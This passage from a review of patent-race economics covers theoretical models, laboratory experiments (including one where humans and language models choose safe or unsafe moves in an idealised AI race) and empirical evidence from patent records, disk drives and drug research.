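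The result is so stark because these races involve no luck. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds it. In the paper's main model, a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead of its rival. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. The follower does not quit, but effort drops sharply once one player gets ahead, and the leader becomes very likely to win.

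Luck by itself thus slows the leader's escape without reversing it. Doraszelski obtained the opposite pattern by changing what past research does. In stage models, a lab's past work matters only when it completes a stage. In Doraszelski's model, each bit of research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises the chance of success from then on. The hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is current research, z is the stock of knowledge, and λ and γ measure how much each contributes. If ψ is greater than 1, each extra unit of knowledge helps more than the last. The stock grows with research and loses a fraction δ of its value per unit of time, for instance because experienced staff leave.

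A firm in this model does research both to succeed today and to build a stock of knowledge that may bring success later. A firm with a large stock already has a good chance of winning without much further effort, so it tends to cut back. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect, and finds that the follower eventually works harder than the leader because of it. Early in a race with ψ above 1, however, the follower may work less than the leader, because knowledge helps mainly in large amounts.

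Depreciation also narrows the gap directly. If the leader has 100 units of knowledge, the follower has 50, and each loses 10 percent a year, the leader loses 10 units and the follower loses 5. The leader must add 5 more units a year than the follower to keep the gap at 50. But the leader may remain the favourite while the gap is closing, as Alder did when Birch worked at twice its rate.

Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome as an example of catching up. The company Celera Genomics entered as the underdog in 1998 and, by Doraszelski's account, beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. The example only partly fits the theory, because the public project, which was ahead in 1998, also sped up in response and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

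### An incumbent's choice in the next race

When races follow one another, the winner of the last race enters the next with a product already on the market, which can make it more or less eager to win. Gilbert and Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), which Vickers analyses at length, argues that it can be more eager. They treat the race as an auction in which the firm willing to spend more gets the patent.

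Suppose a monopolist earns 10 if it keeps its market to itself, but each firm earns 4 if an entrant gets the new patent. The entrant will bid up to 4 for the patent, and the monopolist will bid up to 6, the difference between 10 and 4. The monopolist therefore wins the patent and keeps its monopoly, and it may never use the new invention. It has more to lose than the entrant has to gain because competition would reduce the total profit from 10 to 8.

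The monopolist loses this advantage if either of two patents would let the entrant in, because it must then win both. It would have to pay 4 for each, or 8 in total, to protect 6, so it gives up. The argument also weakens when several firms already share the market. In the earlier textbook market, where two sellers earn 0.22 between them, a third firm would earn 0.063, while its arrival would cost each existing firm only 0.049. Neither would outbid it alone, but they would if they pooled their money.

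Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that whoever wins the patent could sell it. If firms can trade patents freely, the firm that is better at research wins the race and the monopolist has no reason to outspend it. Vickers thinks this objection rarely overturns Gilbert and Newbery's result, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly, and an experienced incumbent is often at least as good at research as its rival.

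Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) posed the better-known challenge. In its model, neither firm knows when the discovery will arrive, and both choose their research rates at the same time. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the entrant gains the full value of the new monopoly because it starts with nothing. The incumbent would partly be replacing its own profits, and it can expect to keep those profits longer by slowing its research. It therefore invests less than the entrant and is less likely to win.

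The incumbent's disadvantage grows with the expected length of the race. If the prize in the one-stage race is 1 and the incumbent earns 0.05 a year until somebody succeeds, the incumbent wins 49 percent of the time. The disadvantage is small because the race lasts only about nine months on average, so slowing down protects very little profit. If research costs ten times as much, the expected wait is about seven years and the incumbent's chance falls to 44 percent. In this model, faster research tools make incumbents less reluctant to replace their own products.

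The result reverses if the incumbent can delay the discovery by working less. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction it cannot, because if it does not buy the patent, the entrant takes it at almost the same moment, so the old profits end either way. When the discovery date is uncertain, the incumbent has something to gain from going slowly. Vickers cautions that the two models also differ in the order of moves, which matters too, and Gilbert and Newbery constructed a case without uncertainty in which the entrant is more likely to win. If the invention is only a minor improvement, the incumbent's wish to keep the entrant out can outweigh its reluctance to replace itself.

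*Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) supports this reading. Its model keeps the discovery date uncertain but lets the incumbent commit to its research spending before anyone else. If the number of rivals is fixed, the incumbent commits to even less research, because its rivals then slow down too. If anyone may enter, new firms make up for any research the incumbent cuts, and the discovery arrives just as soon. The incumbent therefore cannot prolong its old profits by holding back, and it invests more than any entrant.

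### Small steps, cycles and gambles

Over a long series of races, these incentives can produce a lasting leader or regular changes at the top. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, study pairs of firms that innovate repeatedly. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead. It can catch up with one success, however wide the gap, or by imitation, without any research of its own.

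If each innovation is very large, a firm one step ahead already earns close to the maximum profit and has little reason to keep innovating. In this case, level firms do the most research, followers do less, and leaders do almost none, so gaps close. If each innovation is very small, leaders and level firms do about the same amount of research, while a follower five steps behind does about five times as much, because one success closes the entire five-step gap.

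That last result does not hold if the two firms' products are identical and customers care only about price. Firms that are level then compete away their profits, so a follower gains almost nothing by drawing level and does almost no research. It can close the gap only through imitation. Vickers found a similar pattern in a sequence of patent races, where fierce competition for customers can lead to growing concentration, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leader. A winner-take-all product market can therefore entrench a leader even when research is open to both firms.

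Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation nearly always speeds up growth, because it brings firms level more often, and firms usually compete hardest when they are level. A lot of imitation pushes growth towards zero, because leads no longer last long enough to pay for the research that produced them.

In *Leadership Cycles*, Denicolò and Zanchettin (2010) model a race in which outsiders can leapfrog the leader, but the leader can do research more cheaply. A new leader still faces price competition from the product it has just beaten, so another innovation would raise its profit substantially, and it keeps doing research. Each further innovation adds less profit, and eventually the leader stops doing research, an outsider overtakes it, and a new cycle begins.

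A leader can avoid being replaced if its cost advantage is large enough. Suppose each innovation raises the value of an established monopoly from 100 to 125. The monopolist gains 25 by making the innovation, whereas an outsider with the same prospects would gain 125. Research must therefore cost the monopolist at most a fifth of what it costs outsiders. When the advantage is larger than that, only leaders do research, and they are never replaced. Denicolò and Zanchettin assume that the cost advantage does not grow too quickly with the lead. It might grow faster than they assume if a leader's AI systems helped to build their successors, and the leader would then have less reason to stop doing research.

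Followers can also change their methods. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016), a firm can use a standard method, which costs a follower more the further it falls behind, or a "crazy" one, which succeeds less often but costs the same at any distance. Success with either method puts the follower in front. If the crazy method is one-third as likely to work for the same effort, a follower switches to it only when the standard method costs more than three times as much as the crazy one. After the switch, the leader cannot discourage the follower by pulling further ahead.

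Andrews illustrates this with two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller. In the 1980s, most researchers expected organic compounds to yield superconductors that worked at higher temperatures. Bednorz and Müller, who were not experts in those compounds, tried a different class of materials, perovskites, and broke the temperature record. When the crazy method becomes cheaper, both firms also work less hard while the gap between them is small, because a firm loses less by falling behind and gains less from a big lead.

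The results depend heavily on the assumptions, as Reinganum remarked in *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations* (1985), so the models are most useful as a guide to which facts about a race to look for. Those facts can have opposing effects. For example, a leader's visible progress may deter its rivals, but it may also let them copy its work.

| Condition | Favours increasing dominance | Favours catching up | Models |
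|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of progress | Labs see each other's progress at once, so the leader can respond in time | Labs learn of progress late, so a follower can draw level before the leader reacts | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Size of steps | A follower must repeat many small steps one at a time | One success can erase the gap or put the follower in front | Aghion and colleagues; Andrews |
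| Luck | Progress is predictable, or luck affects only the final discovery | Luck along the way can change who is ahead | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Spillovers | A follower must do all the research itself | A follower can learn from the leader's work | Aghion and colleagues |
| Depreciation of knowledge | Past research keeps its value | Old knowledge loses value, which costs the leader more | Doraszelski |
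| Self-replacement | The leader cannot prolong its current profits by slowing down | The leader keeps its current profits for longer if it slows down | Etro; Vickers |

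## Laboratory experiments on races

In a laboratory race, volunteers act as companies, pay for progress out of their earnings and take home more money if they win. The experimenter controls the size of a lead and what each player can see, so these experiments are well suited to testing the prediction that a small lead makes a rival give up.

### Followers quit late

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested this prediction with 94 people in Montreal. Each person played ten races against randomly drawn opponents, for a total of 470 races. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of play money, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, both players chose at the same time to buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units, or two points for 0.8 units. If both bought something, each also received a free point,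 which represented a spillover. Players could see each other's points and past choices.

A follower two or more points behind should quit at once, as in the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. The leader should then move to the finish one point at a time. Tied players should each buy two points every round. The table shows what people did when the gap was two to four points.

| Gap between the players | Follower buys nothing | Follower buys two points | Leader buys two points |
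|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, for any gap of two or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| Three points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| Four points | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers did quit, but much later than they should have. They had to be five or more points behind before they bought nothing almost every time (94 percent of cases on average). Leaders also worked harder than the theory predicts, which is understandable when the rival is still trying. The followers' persistence seldom changed the result, since players with a head start won about 95 percent of the time.

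Late quitting also changes which races are wasteful. When players started level and had all 16 points to collect, they lost 27 percent of the most they could have earned together, less than the 38 percent the theory predicts. When one player had a two-point head start, pairs lost 20 percent, although the theory predicts no loss because the follower should never spend anything. Play moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session.

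Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more after a spillover. But spillovers occurred only when both players had just invested, so the result may simply mean that people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

An earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002) found little support for Harris and Vickers's prediction that leaders outspend followers when progress involves luck. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In the Montreal experiment, leaders did invest more on average (1.47 points a round against 0.84 for followers in the longer races), but much of that difference came from followers who were far behind. At a gap of three points, followers bought two points about as often as leaders did. Both experiments suggest that people who are slightly behind keep competing.

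Competition for customers can discourage players who are behind in a race. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) in which pairs of players innovated step by step and earned more when they were ahead. When the experimenters increased product competition, players who were level invested more and followers invested less. This agrees with the theory that a follower has little reason to catch up if doing so only starts a price war. Kassab and Xie also cite Silipo (2005), who let players choose whether to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish.

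The players in Montreal raced towards a fixed target of 16 points. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races without a finish line, in which one prize follows another. In theory, a small change in the rules can decide whether the players keep competing or one becomes a lasting leader who faces little challenge. People reacted to such changes much less than the theory predicts, and most versions of the race drifted towards a lasting leader. Investment was highest when the rivals were close, as the paper's 2008 version had reported. A simple wish to beat the other player explained little of this. A model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes fitted the data well.

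These endless races are the best laboratory evidence for increasing dominance. A follower who keeps competing does not necessarily catch up, as the Montreal races also show.

### One prize or several

The theory of prize division is mainly about how hard people will work. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, also studied how new people's ideas were. They ran a software contest in Baja California, Mexico, with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher. The 184 people who signed up, 91 of them in teams, had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access good medical equipment.

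Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned individuals and teams to one of two prize schemes, each worth $15,000 in total. In one, the best entry won everything. In the other, the ten best entries won prizes, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 for each place from fifth to tenth. Everyone had the same deadline and judges ranked the entries, so finishing early earned nothing.

| | One prize | Ten prizes | Probability of a difference at least this large by chance |
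|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted an entry | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Overall rank (higher is better) | 2.74 | 2.43 | 23% |
| Rank for novelty (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |

Winner-take-all did not deter people from entering, and the work it produced was more novel. Graff Zivin and Lyons think a single large prize encourages people to take risks on unproven ideas. However, participants who were more willing to take risks did no better under winner-take-all than cautious ones, although they should have if this explanation were right. There were also only 42 entries, and winner-take-all did not clearly improve scores on the judges' other four criteria. Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

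*Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, by Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, reports an online experiment with two contests in a row, which allowed it to measure how losing the first affected behavior in the second. Half of the participants competed for one prize, and the other half competed for the same total divided among the top 20. Winner-take-all produced better ideas in the first contest, but only 37 percent of its participants came back for the second, compared with 50 percent of those in the multiple-prize group. People who had won nothing also made less effort the second time, and multiple prizes produced the better ideas in that contest.

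According to *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, people take a prize as a sign that they are good at the task, so they feel more capable and stay motivated. Data from a real platform for such contests showed the same tendency. Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann report in *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes* that 65 percent of contributors in an online panel did not come back more than twice.

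The prize rule in one race can therefore affect who enters the next. A sponsor with only one problem to solve may do best with one large prize, but a sponsor who needs the same contestants again has a reason to give prizes to more of them. The effect is probably weaker among companies, whose researchers receive a salary whether they win or lose.

### A race with an unsafe shortcut

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave players a faster but riskier way to advance. About 340 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player received 1 for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the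 Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

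Applying these rules to a race of exactly nine rounds gives the following expected earnings for one player.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

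A lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize, so choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe raises expected earnings by at least two-thirds, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players always choose Unsafe, they lose most of what they could have earned, except when the risk is low.

From the second round on, players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

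Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made people choose Unsafe is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han examined this question after their original predictions had failed. In their fullest statistical model, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but the result barely reached significance (p = 0.048). It lost significance when the model left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). A simpler model, which assumed that a player's position had the same effect whatever the two players had just done, showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The effect of falling behind is hard to measure partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who like to play Unsafe.

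The evidence that players responded to each other is better. In the simpler model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The link was weaker in the analysis planned in advance (p = 0.057). It also does not prove that one Unsafe choice causes the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. If the effect is real, a single reckless company could make others reckless, wherever they stand in the race.

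The setback in this game harms only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others. They would need to do so in Gan's model, where one lab's catastrophe destroys all three.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They also rebuilt a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players gradually adopt whichever of four simple strategies earns the most. The table shows how often the simulated players, the people and five of the models chose Unsafe.

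| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (OpenAI) | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People responded far less to the risk than the simulated players did, as they had responded too little to the rules in the endless races. The language models showed no common pattern. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5 nano was careful throughout. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to a switch, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

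Each model also tended to play in a few similar ways, while people varied widely. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, all eleven occurred among the human players, but every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. A group of identical AI agents may therefore behave much more uniformly than a group of people, even if its average behavior is similar to theirs.

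Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4 nano did so 84 and 87 percent of the time. Adding rivals had no consistent effect on either model, and the instructions mattered far more. Describing the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

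It is unclear how well these models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one other model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but without giving them the same test, we can't tell whether an Unsafe choice was a strategy or a mistake.

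### Small stakes and fresh starts

The experiments may exaggerate how long followers stay in a race. One more round at full speed cost a volunteer in Montreal 20 Canadian cents, which someone might pay just to stay in the game, whereas a company that is behind may have to spend millions to continue. On the other hand, the volunteers came closer to the theory with practice, which a company may not get because it may run a particular race only once.

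The races were also short. The Montreal sessions took about two hours, including instructions, and the whole online AI experiment took about 20 minutes. Participants had no time to hire staff, raise money or try a new method. Spillovers were mostly missing too. Kassab and Xie included one, but it was fixed and reached only players who were investing.

In the Montreal races and the idealised AI race, past progress did not make further progress easier, which is their most important limitation as models of automated AI research. A step cost the leader as much as it cost the follower, and no winnings or knowledge carried over into another race. To test whether a lead compounds, an experimenter would have to make each step cheaper for players who had already taken more.

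## Evidence from patents and competing firms

Experimenters know who is competing in a laboratory race, but public records of real patent races usually show only the winner. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray are a famous exception, because both filed for the telephone on February 14, 1876. Economists modeled patent races for decades before anyone could estimate how many patents resulted from a race.

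### How common patent races are

In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) identify the losers of patent races from patent examiners' rejections. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. During that time, a second firm may file for the same invention, believing it is first. The second application's examiner must reject any claim that an earlier document already describes in full, and names that document in the written rejection. Thompson and Kuhn count two applications as a race if the firms filed within 18 months of each other and the examiner rejected claims in the later application because of the earlier one.

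To find such pairs, they converted 4.2 million scanned documents from examiners into text and searched for the standard wording of these rejections. The patents in their sample date from 1998 to early 2012. In one pair from 2005, the companies Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter applied eight months apart for patents on ways of detecting events in the heart. Both got a patent, but the examiner refused part of what Pacesetter had asked for.

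About 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races of this kind. Some of the firms probably did not know they had a rival. The method misses races in which a firm gave up before filing, because there is no second application to find, and races in which a firm withdrew its application before publication, because that application stays secret. Thompson and Kuhn also left out applications that build on an earlier or foreign filing, because the 18-month period is counted differently for them. Their count therefore cannot show how often followers quit early, as the model by Fudenberg and colleagues predicts they will. It does show that many firms keep going until they have something to patent, much like the volunteers in Montreal who stayed in races they were losing.

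An older measure gives a very different picture of where races happen. Until 2013, a firm that filed second could still get the US patent by proving that it had invented first. The patent office settled these disputes in a procedure called an interference, or priority contest. Cohen and Ishii (2006), in *Competition, innovation and racing for priority*, examined 668 contests that began between 1988 and 1994. The next table compares their rates with Thompson and Kuhn's. Thompson and Kuhn's figures for individual fields are for 2005, and Cohen and Ishii group computers with communications.

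| Field | Patents in races | Patented applications in priority contests |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Computers | 15.7% | 0.3% |
| Communications | 13% | 0.3% |
| All fields | 10–11% | 0.6% |

The two measures agree in biotechnology, but in computers Thompson and Kuhn's is about fifty times the one based on priority contests. The data come from different periods, but the gap more likely arises because the measures count different things. Thompson and Kuhn count a race when even a single claim is rejected. A priority contest typically cost more than $650,000 in lawyers' fees, so a firm would fight one only over something valuable that it could not work around. A software company can often drop the disputed claim and patent the rest of its program, whereas a company that has claimed one particular molecule may have nothing left to patent. Cohen and Ishii also found that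 contests cluster in fields where patents give strong protection. Near-simultaneous invention may therefore be most common in computing, while races for a prize that cannot be shared may be more common in biotechnology.

In these contests, the first to file was also not always the first to invent. The earlier filer won 59 percent of Cohen and Ishii's cases and the later filer 28 percent. In *Are the U.S. Patent Priority Rules Really Necessary?*, Lemley and Chien (2003) found that the first to invent was the last to file in more than 40 percent of the disputes they studied. These figures exaggerate how often the first inventor files later, since a late filer has little reason to start a contest unless it can prove an early invention date. Under today's first-to-file rule, those late filers would lose even if they had invented first.

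### What the winner gains

The loser of a patent race usually gets a patent too. Two firms working on the same idea seldom design exactly the same thing, so the loser can give up the overlapping claims and keep the others. Thompson and Kuhn found that 67 percent of losers ended up with a patent. In a 2019 talk, they contrasted the "winner takes all" of theory with the "winner takes more" of practice.

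Losers abandon their applications more often than winners. According to a 2020 press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where Thompson worked, they were almost three times as likely to do so. That matches one comparison in the 2017 paper, in which 33 percent of losers and about 12 percent of winners abandoned their applications. When the firms had filed within six months of each other, the figures were 32.8 and 17.9 percent, so losers were less than twice as likely to abandon theirs.

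Losers that persist wait about eight months longer than winners for their patent and get a narrower one. They add 15 more words to their main claim, and each added condition usually reduces what the patent covers. These patents still have value, since about 92 percent of both winners and losers paid the first renewal fee, compared with 85 percent of all patent owners. By the second fee, winners were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have kept their patents.

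To estimate how winning a patent race affects a firm's later research, Thompson and Kuhn compared only winners and losers that had filed within six months of each other. Comparing all winners and losers could mislead, because better firms may both win more races and do more research afterwards. In a close race, something as trivial as a patent lawyer's illness may decide who files first. Among publicly traded companies, winners and losers had similar revenue, assets and staff before the race. Each of the 100 firms with the most patents won about half its races, and their win rates varied no more than chance would produce.

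In the close races that Thompson and Kuhn studied, winners did 14 percent more follow-on work than losers and were 11 percent more likely to do any. Winners' later patents were closer in content to the patent they had won, while losers moved to related problems. This is the best causal evidence on patent races, since the order of filing was close to random. The measure of follow-on work is less reliable, because it counts later patents in which a firm cited its own patent from the race, and firms differ in how readily they cite themselves. Some of the closeness in content comes from additional applications on the same invention rather than new research.

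The 14 percent is a difference between two firms, so it does not show whether winning encouraged the winner or losing discouraged the loser, and it leaves out the effect on other firms. *Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit*, which studies what happens when courts strike down patents, notes that it is one of few causal studies of whether patents encourage innovation, and that earlier ones disagree. Removing a patent can start a new race to build on the invention, so the winner's extra research may come at the expense of research by other firms.

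The gap is small, whatever its cause. If the winner does 14 percent more follow-on work than the loser, it does 53 percent of the pair's total. Thompson and Kuhn regard 14 percent as a lower bound because they could measure the gap only when both firms received patents, which leaves out the losers that gave up. But even if every firm that abandoned its application also stopped all related research, combining the abandonment rates in the close races with the 14 percent would raise the winner's share to only about 58 percent.

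Winning one race made no measurable difference to a company's total research spending or profit. A firm in 100 even races will usually win between 40 and 60, so its wins and losses nearly cancel out. This doesn't happen in models where each firm runs a single race. A start-up with one project is closer to those models, and a single loss could do it serious harm.

### Whether leaders stay ahead

Thompson and Kuhn's sample cannot show whether strong firms tend to beat weak ones, because the six-month comparison excludes races that one firm wins easily. Following one industry over time helps answer that question. Economists have often chosen hard disk drives, because the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk is a simple measure of who is ahead.

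Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive firms that trailed the leader innovated more. The pattern remained after Lerner controlled for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and firms leaving the industry. It was weaker when there were many entrants or when firms made drives for their own computers, as one would expect if rivalry caused it. This is evidence of catching up, but it is a correlation. A follower can improve its drives by copying what the leader already sells, whereas the leader has to find something new. Schroth and Szalay, in *Cash Breeds Success*, also point out that the market rewarded any disk-drive firm that innovated, not only the first.

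Leaders may also move slowly because a new product would replace the one they already sell, as in Reinganum's model. Igami (2013) measured this effect among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to innovate before them, yet they innovated later. The wish to protect existing sales explained at least 51 percent of the delay. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the industry's history, so it depends on the model as well as the data.

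*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* divides disk drives from 1977 to 1997 into product generations and reports that leadership persisted in mature generations, where small firms tended to license their inventions. When small firms pioneered a new generation, they sold the product themselves. An industry's leader can therefore become more dominant within one generation and be replaced when the next begins.

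Cohen and Ishii found a similar delay in the priority contests they studied. Suppose an established firm makes an invention in January but waits until October to file, while a challenger invents the same thing and files in June. Under the old rule, the established firm could still win by proving the January date. If established firms tend to delay filing, those that file second should win more often than other firms that file equally late.

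In chemicals, drugs, computers and electronics, being among the twelve largest sellers in its industry gave a firm an advantage equivalent to filing six months sooner. In drugs alone, the advantage was equivalent to about sixteen months, but that estimate was not statistically significant. The overall result was also weak (p = 0.099), and the patent office may simply have favoured large firms. Established firms seemed to file sooner when a rival had already filed (p = 0.079). It is unclear how they would have known about the rival's filing, since US applications then normally stayed secret until the office granted the patent.

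These established firms already had their inventions, so the evidence concerns late filing, whereas Reinganum's model is about low research spending. A firm that appears to be behind may also be ahead in its research.

Other correlational evidence is mixed on whether challengers or market leaders innovate more. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which challengers were more eager to innovate than established firms. Schroth and Szalay cite a study of British firms by Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen in which market leaders innovated more often. The studies may disagree partly because they define a leader differently, since a firm can have the largest sales without the best technology. Successful innovation also increases sales, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

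A natural experiment from the early microchip industry comes closer to isolating the effect of a head start. Before 1957, laboratories made semiconductors from either silicon or germanium, and neither was clearly better. Engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, a new company, then found that a layer of silicon oxide could protect complex circuits. Germanium's oxide was unsuitable, so laboratories that happened to work with silicon suddenly had an advantage.

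*The making of high-tech spillovers* (Zeng, 2025) used those earlier choices to study the effects of this unplanned head start. The head start quickly created leaders in the young industry, and they went on producing more advanced inventions in the fields where they had worked with silicon. They also published manufacturing techniques that could attract customers, while revealing less of what would help their direct competitors. If the choice of material was as good as random, these findings are causal evidence for increasing dominance.

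The silicon laboratories, though, had both a patent date and years of experience with a material that rivals now had to learn to use. In the close races that Thompson and Kuhn studied, both firms had almost finished the same work, and winning made a much smaller difference. A lead probably lasts longer when it comes from skills that rivals lack than when it comes from filing a few months earlier.

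### Rivals and money in drug research

Drug companies should have some of the strongest incentives to race, since a patent on a molecule is hard to work around and the molecule may be worth billions of dollars. In the model where labs pay for research as they go, each lab speeds up when its rival does, so rival drug firms' research spending should rise and fall together.

For *Racing to Invest?* (1994), ten large drug companies gave Cockburn and Henderson internal data showing how much they spent on each research programme, which company accounts do not reveal. Investment was only weakly correlated across firms, and Cohen and Ishii describe the study as finding no support for winner-take-all races. Schroth and Szalay object that the large firms may be racing against smaller ones that the study left out.

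Schroth and Szalay's study covers US drug patents from 1975 to 1999 and a much larger set of companies. It found that firms likely to be in the same race had correlated research budgets. For the more-cited half of patents, the part of spending that racers had in common accounted for 7 to 47 percent of the variation the model explained. But these budgets are for whole companies, and firms in the same line of research may all spend more when a scientific advance opens up new possibilities. That would produce the same correlation even if firms ignored their rivals.

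The study mainly examined whether richer firms were more likely to win races. A firm was more likely to win if it had more cash, and less likely if its rivals had more. Between 1995 and 1999, a firm had an average 8 percent chance of winning a race for the most-cited patents. Raising its cash by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, would have raised that chance to nearly 13 percent. A similar increase in total assets would have doubled it. Before 1985, cash had a clear effect only in races for the most-cited patents.

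A firm could become increasingly dominant if the money from each win paid for its next race. Firms with more past patents were also more likely to win, which fits that idea, but Schroth and Szalay did not follow individual firms from one win to the next. They are also inconsistent about the effect of a valuable recent patent. In their results section, they report that it tends to lower a firm's chance of winning the next race, but in their concluding discussion they state the opposite.

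Schroth and Szalay also had trouble identifying the losers, because they could not observe who was in each race and had to predict it. They assigned 14 firms to each race: the four that owned the most-cited earlier patents and the ten newcomers most likely to enter according to a statistical model. A small company with few patents therefore usually appears in the data only if it wins. The study also covers only publicly listed companies. Schroth and Szalay corrected for hidden strengths that might bring a firm both cash and discoveries, but cash was not randomly assigned, so their causal claim is weaker than Thompson and Kuhn's.

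### How much winners keep, and whether first beats best

Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture only about 2 percent of a discovery's value to society, and none of the evidence above shows that winners capture most of it. His figures also imply that the share of the gain an innovator keeps halves in about three years and falls below 1 percent within nine, so much of the decline happens while a 20-year patent is still in force.

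Drugs are the most likely exception, as Nordhaus noted. But even a drug patent usually covers a molecule and its close relatives rather than every way of treating a disease. A rival can often patent a different molecule that works in the same way, and doctors then choose between the drugs.

The time between the first drug of a given type and the second varies widely. Lovastatin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, reached the US market in 1987, and the second statin followed four years later. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug introduced in 2001, had no rival of the same type for five years. In 2015, the US drug regulator approved the first two drugs in a newer class of cholesterol treatments about a month apart. Sanofi and Regeneron had paid $67.5 million for a voucher for a faster review, and their drug, Praluent, was approved before Amgen's Repatha.

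The first drug to market did not always earn the most. Gleevec outsold its later rivals for as long as its patent lasted, but Lipitor was the fifth statin to reach the US market and became the best-selling drug in the world. Repatha also outsold Praluent, which had reached the market first. These few prominent cases cannot show how often the better drug beats the earlier one, but they show that the first firm's share of revenue can fall below half even when every firm has a valid patent on its own molecule.

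## Evidence from priority races in science

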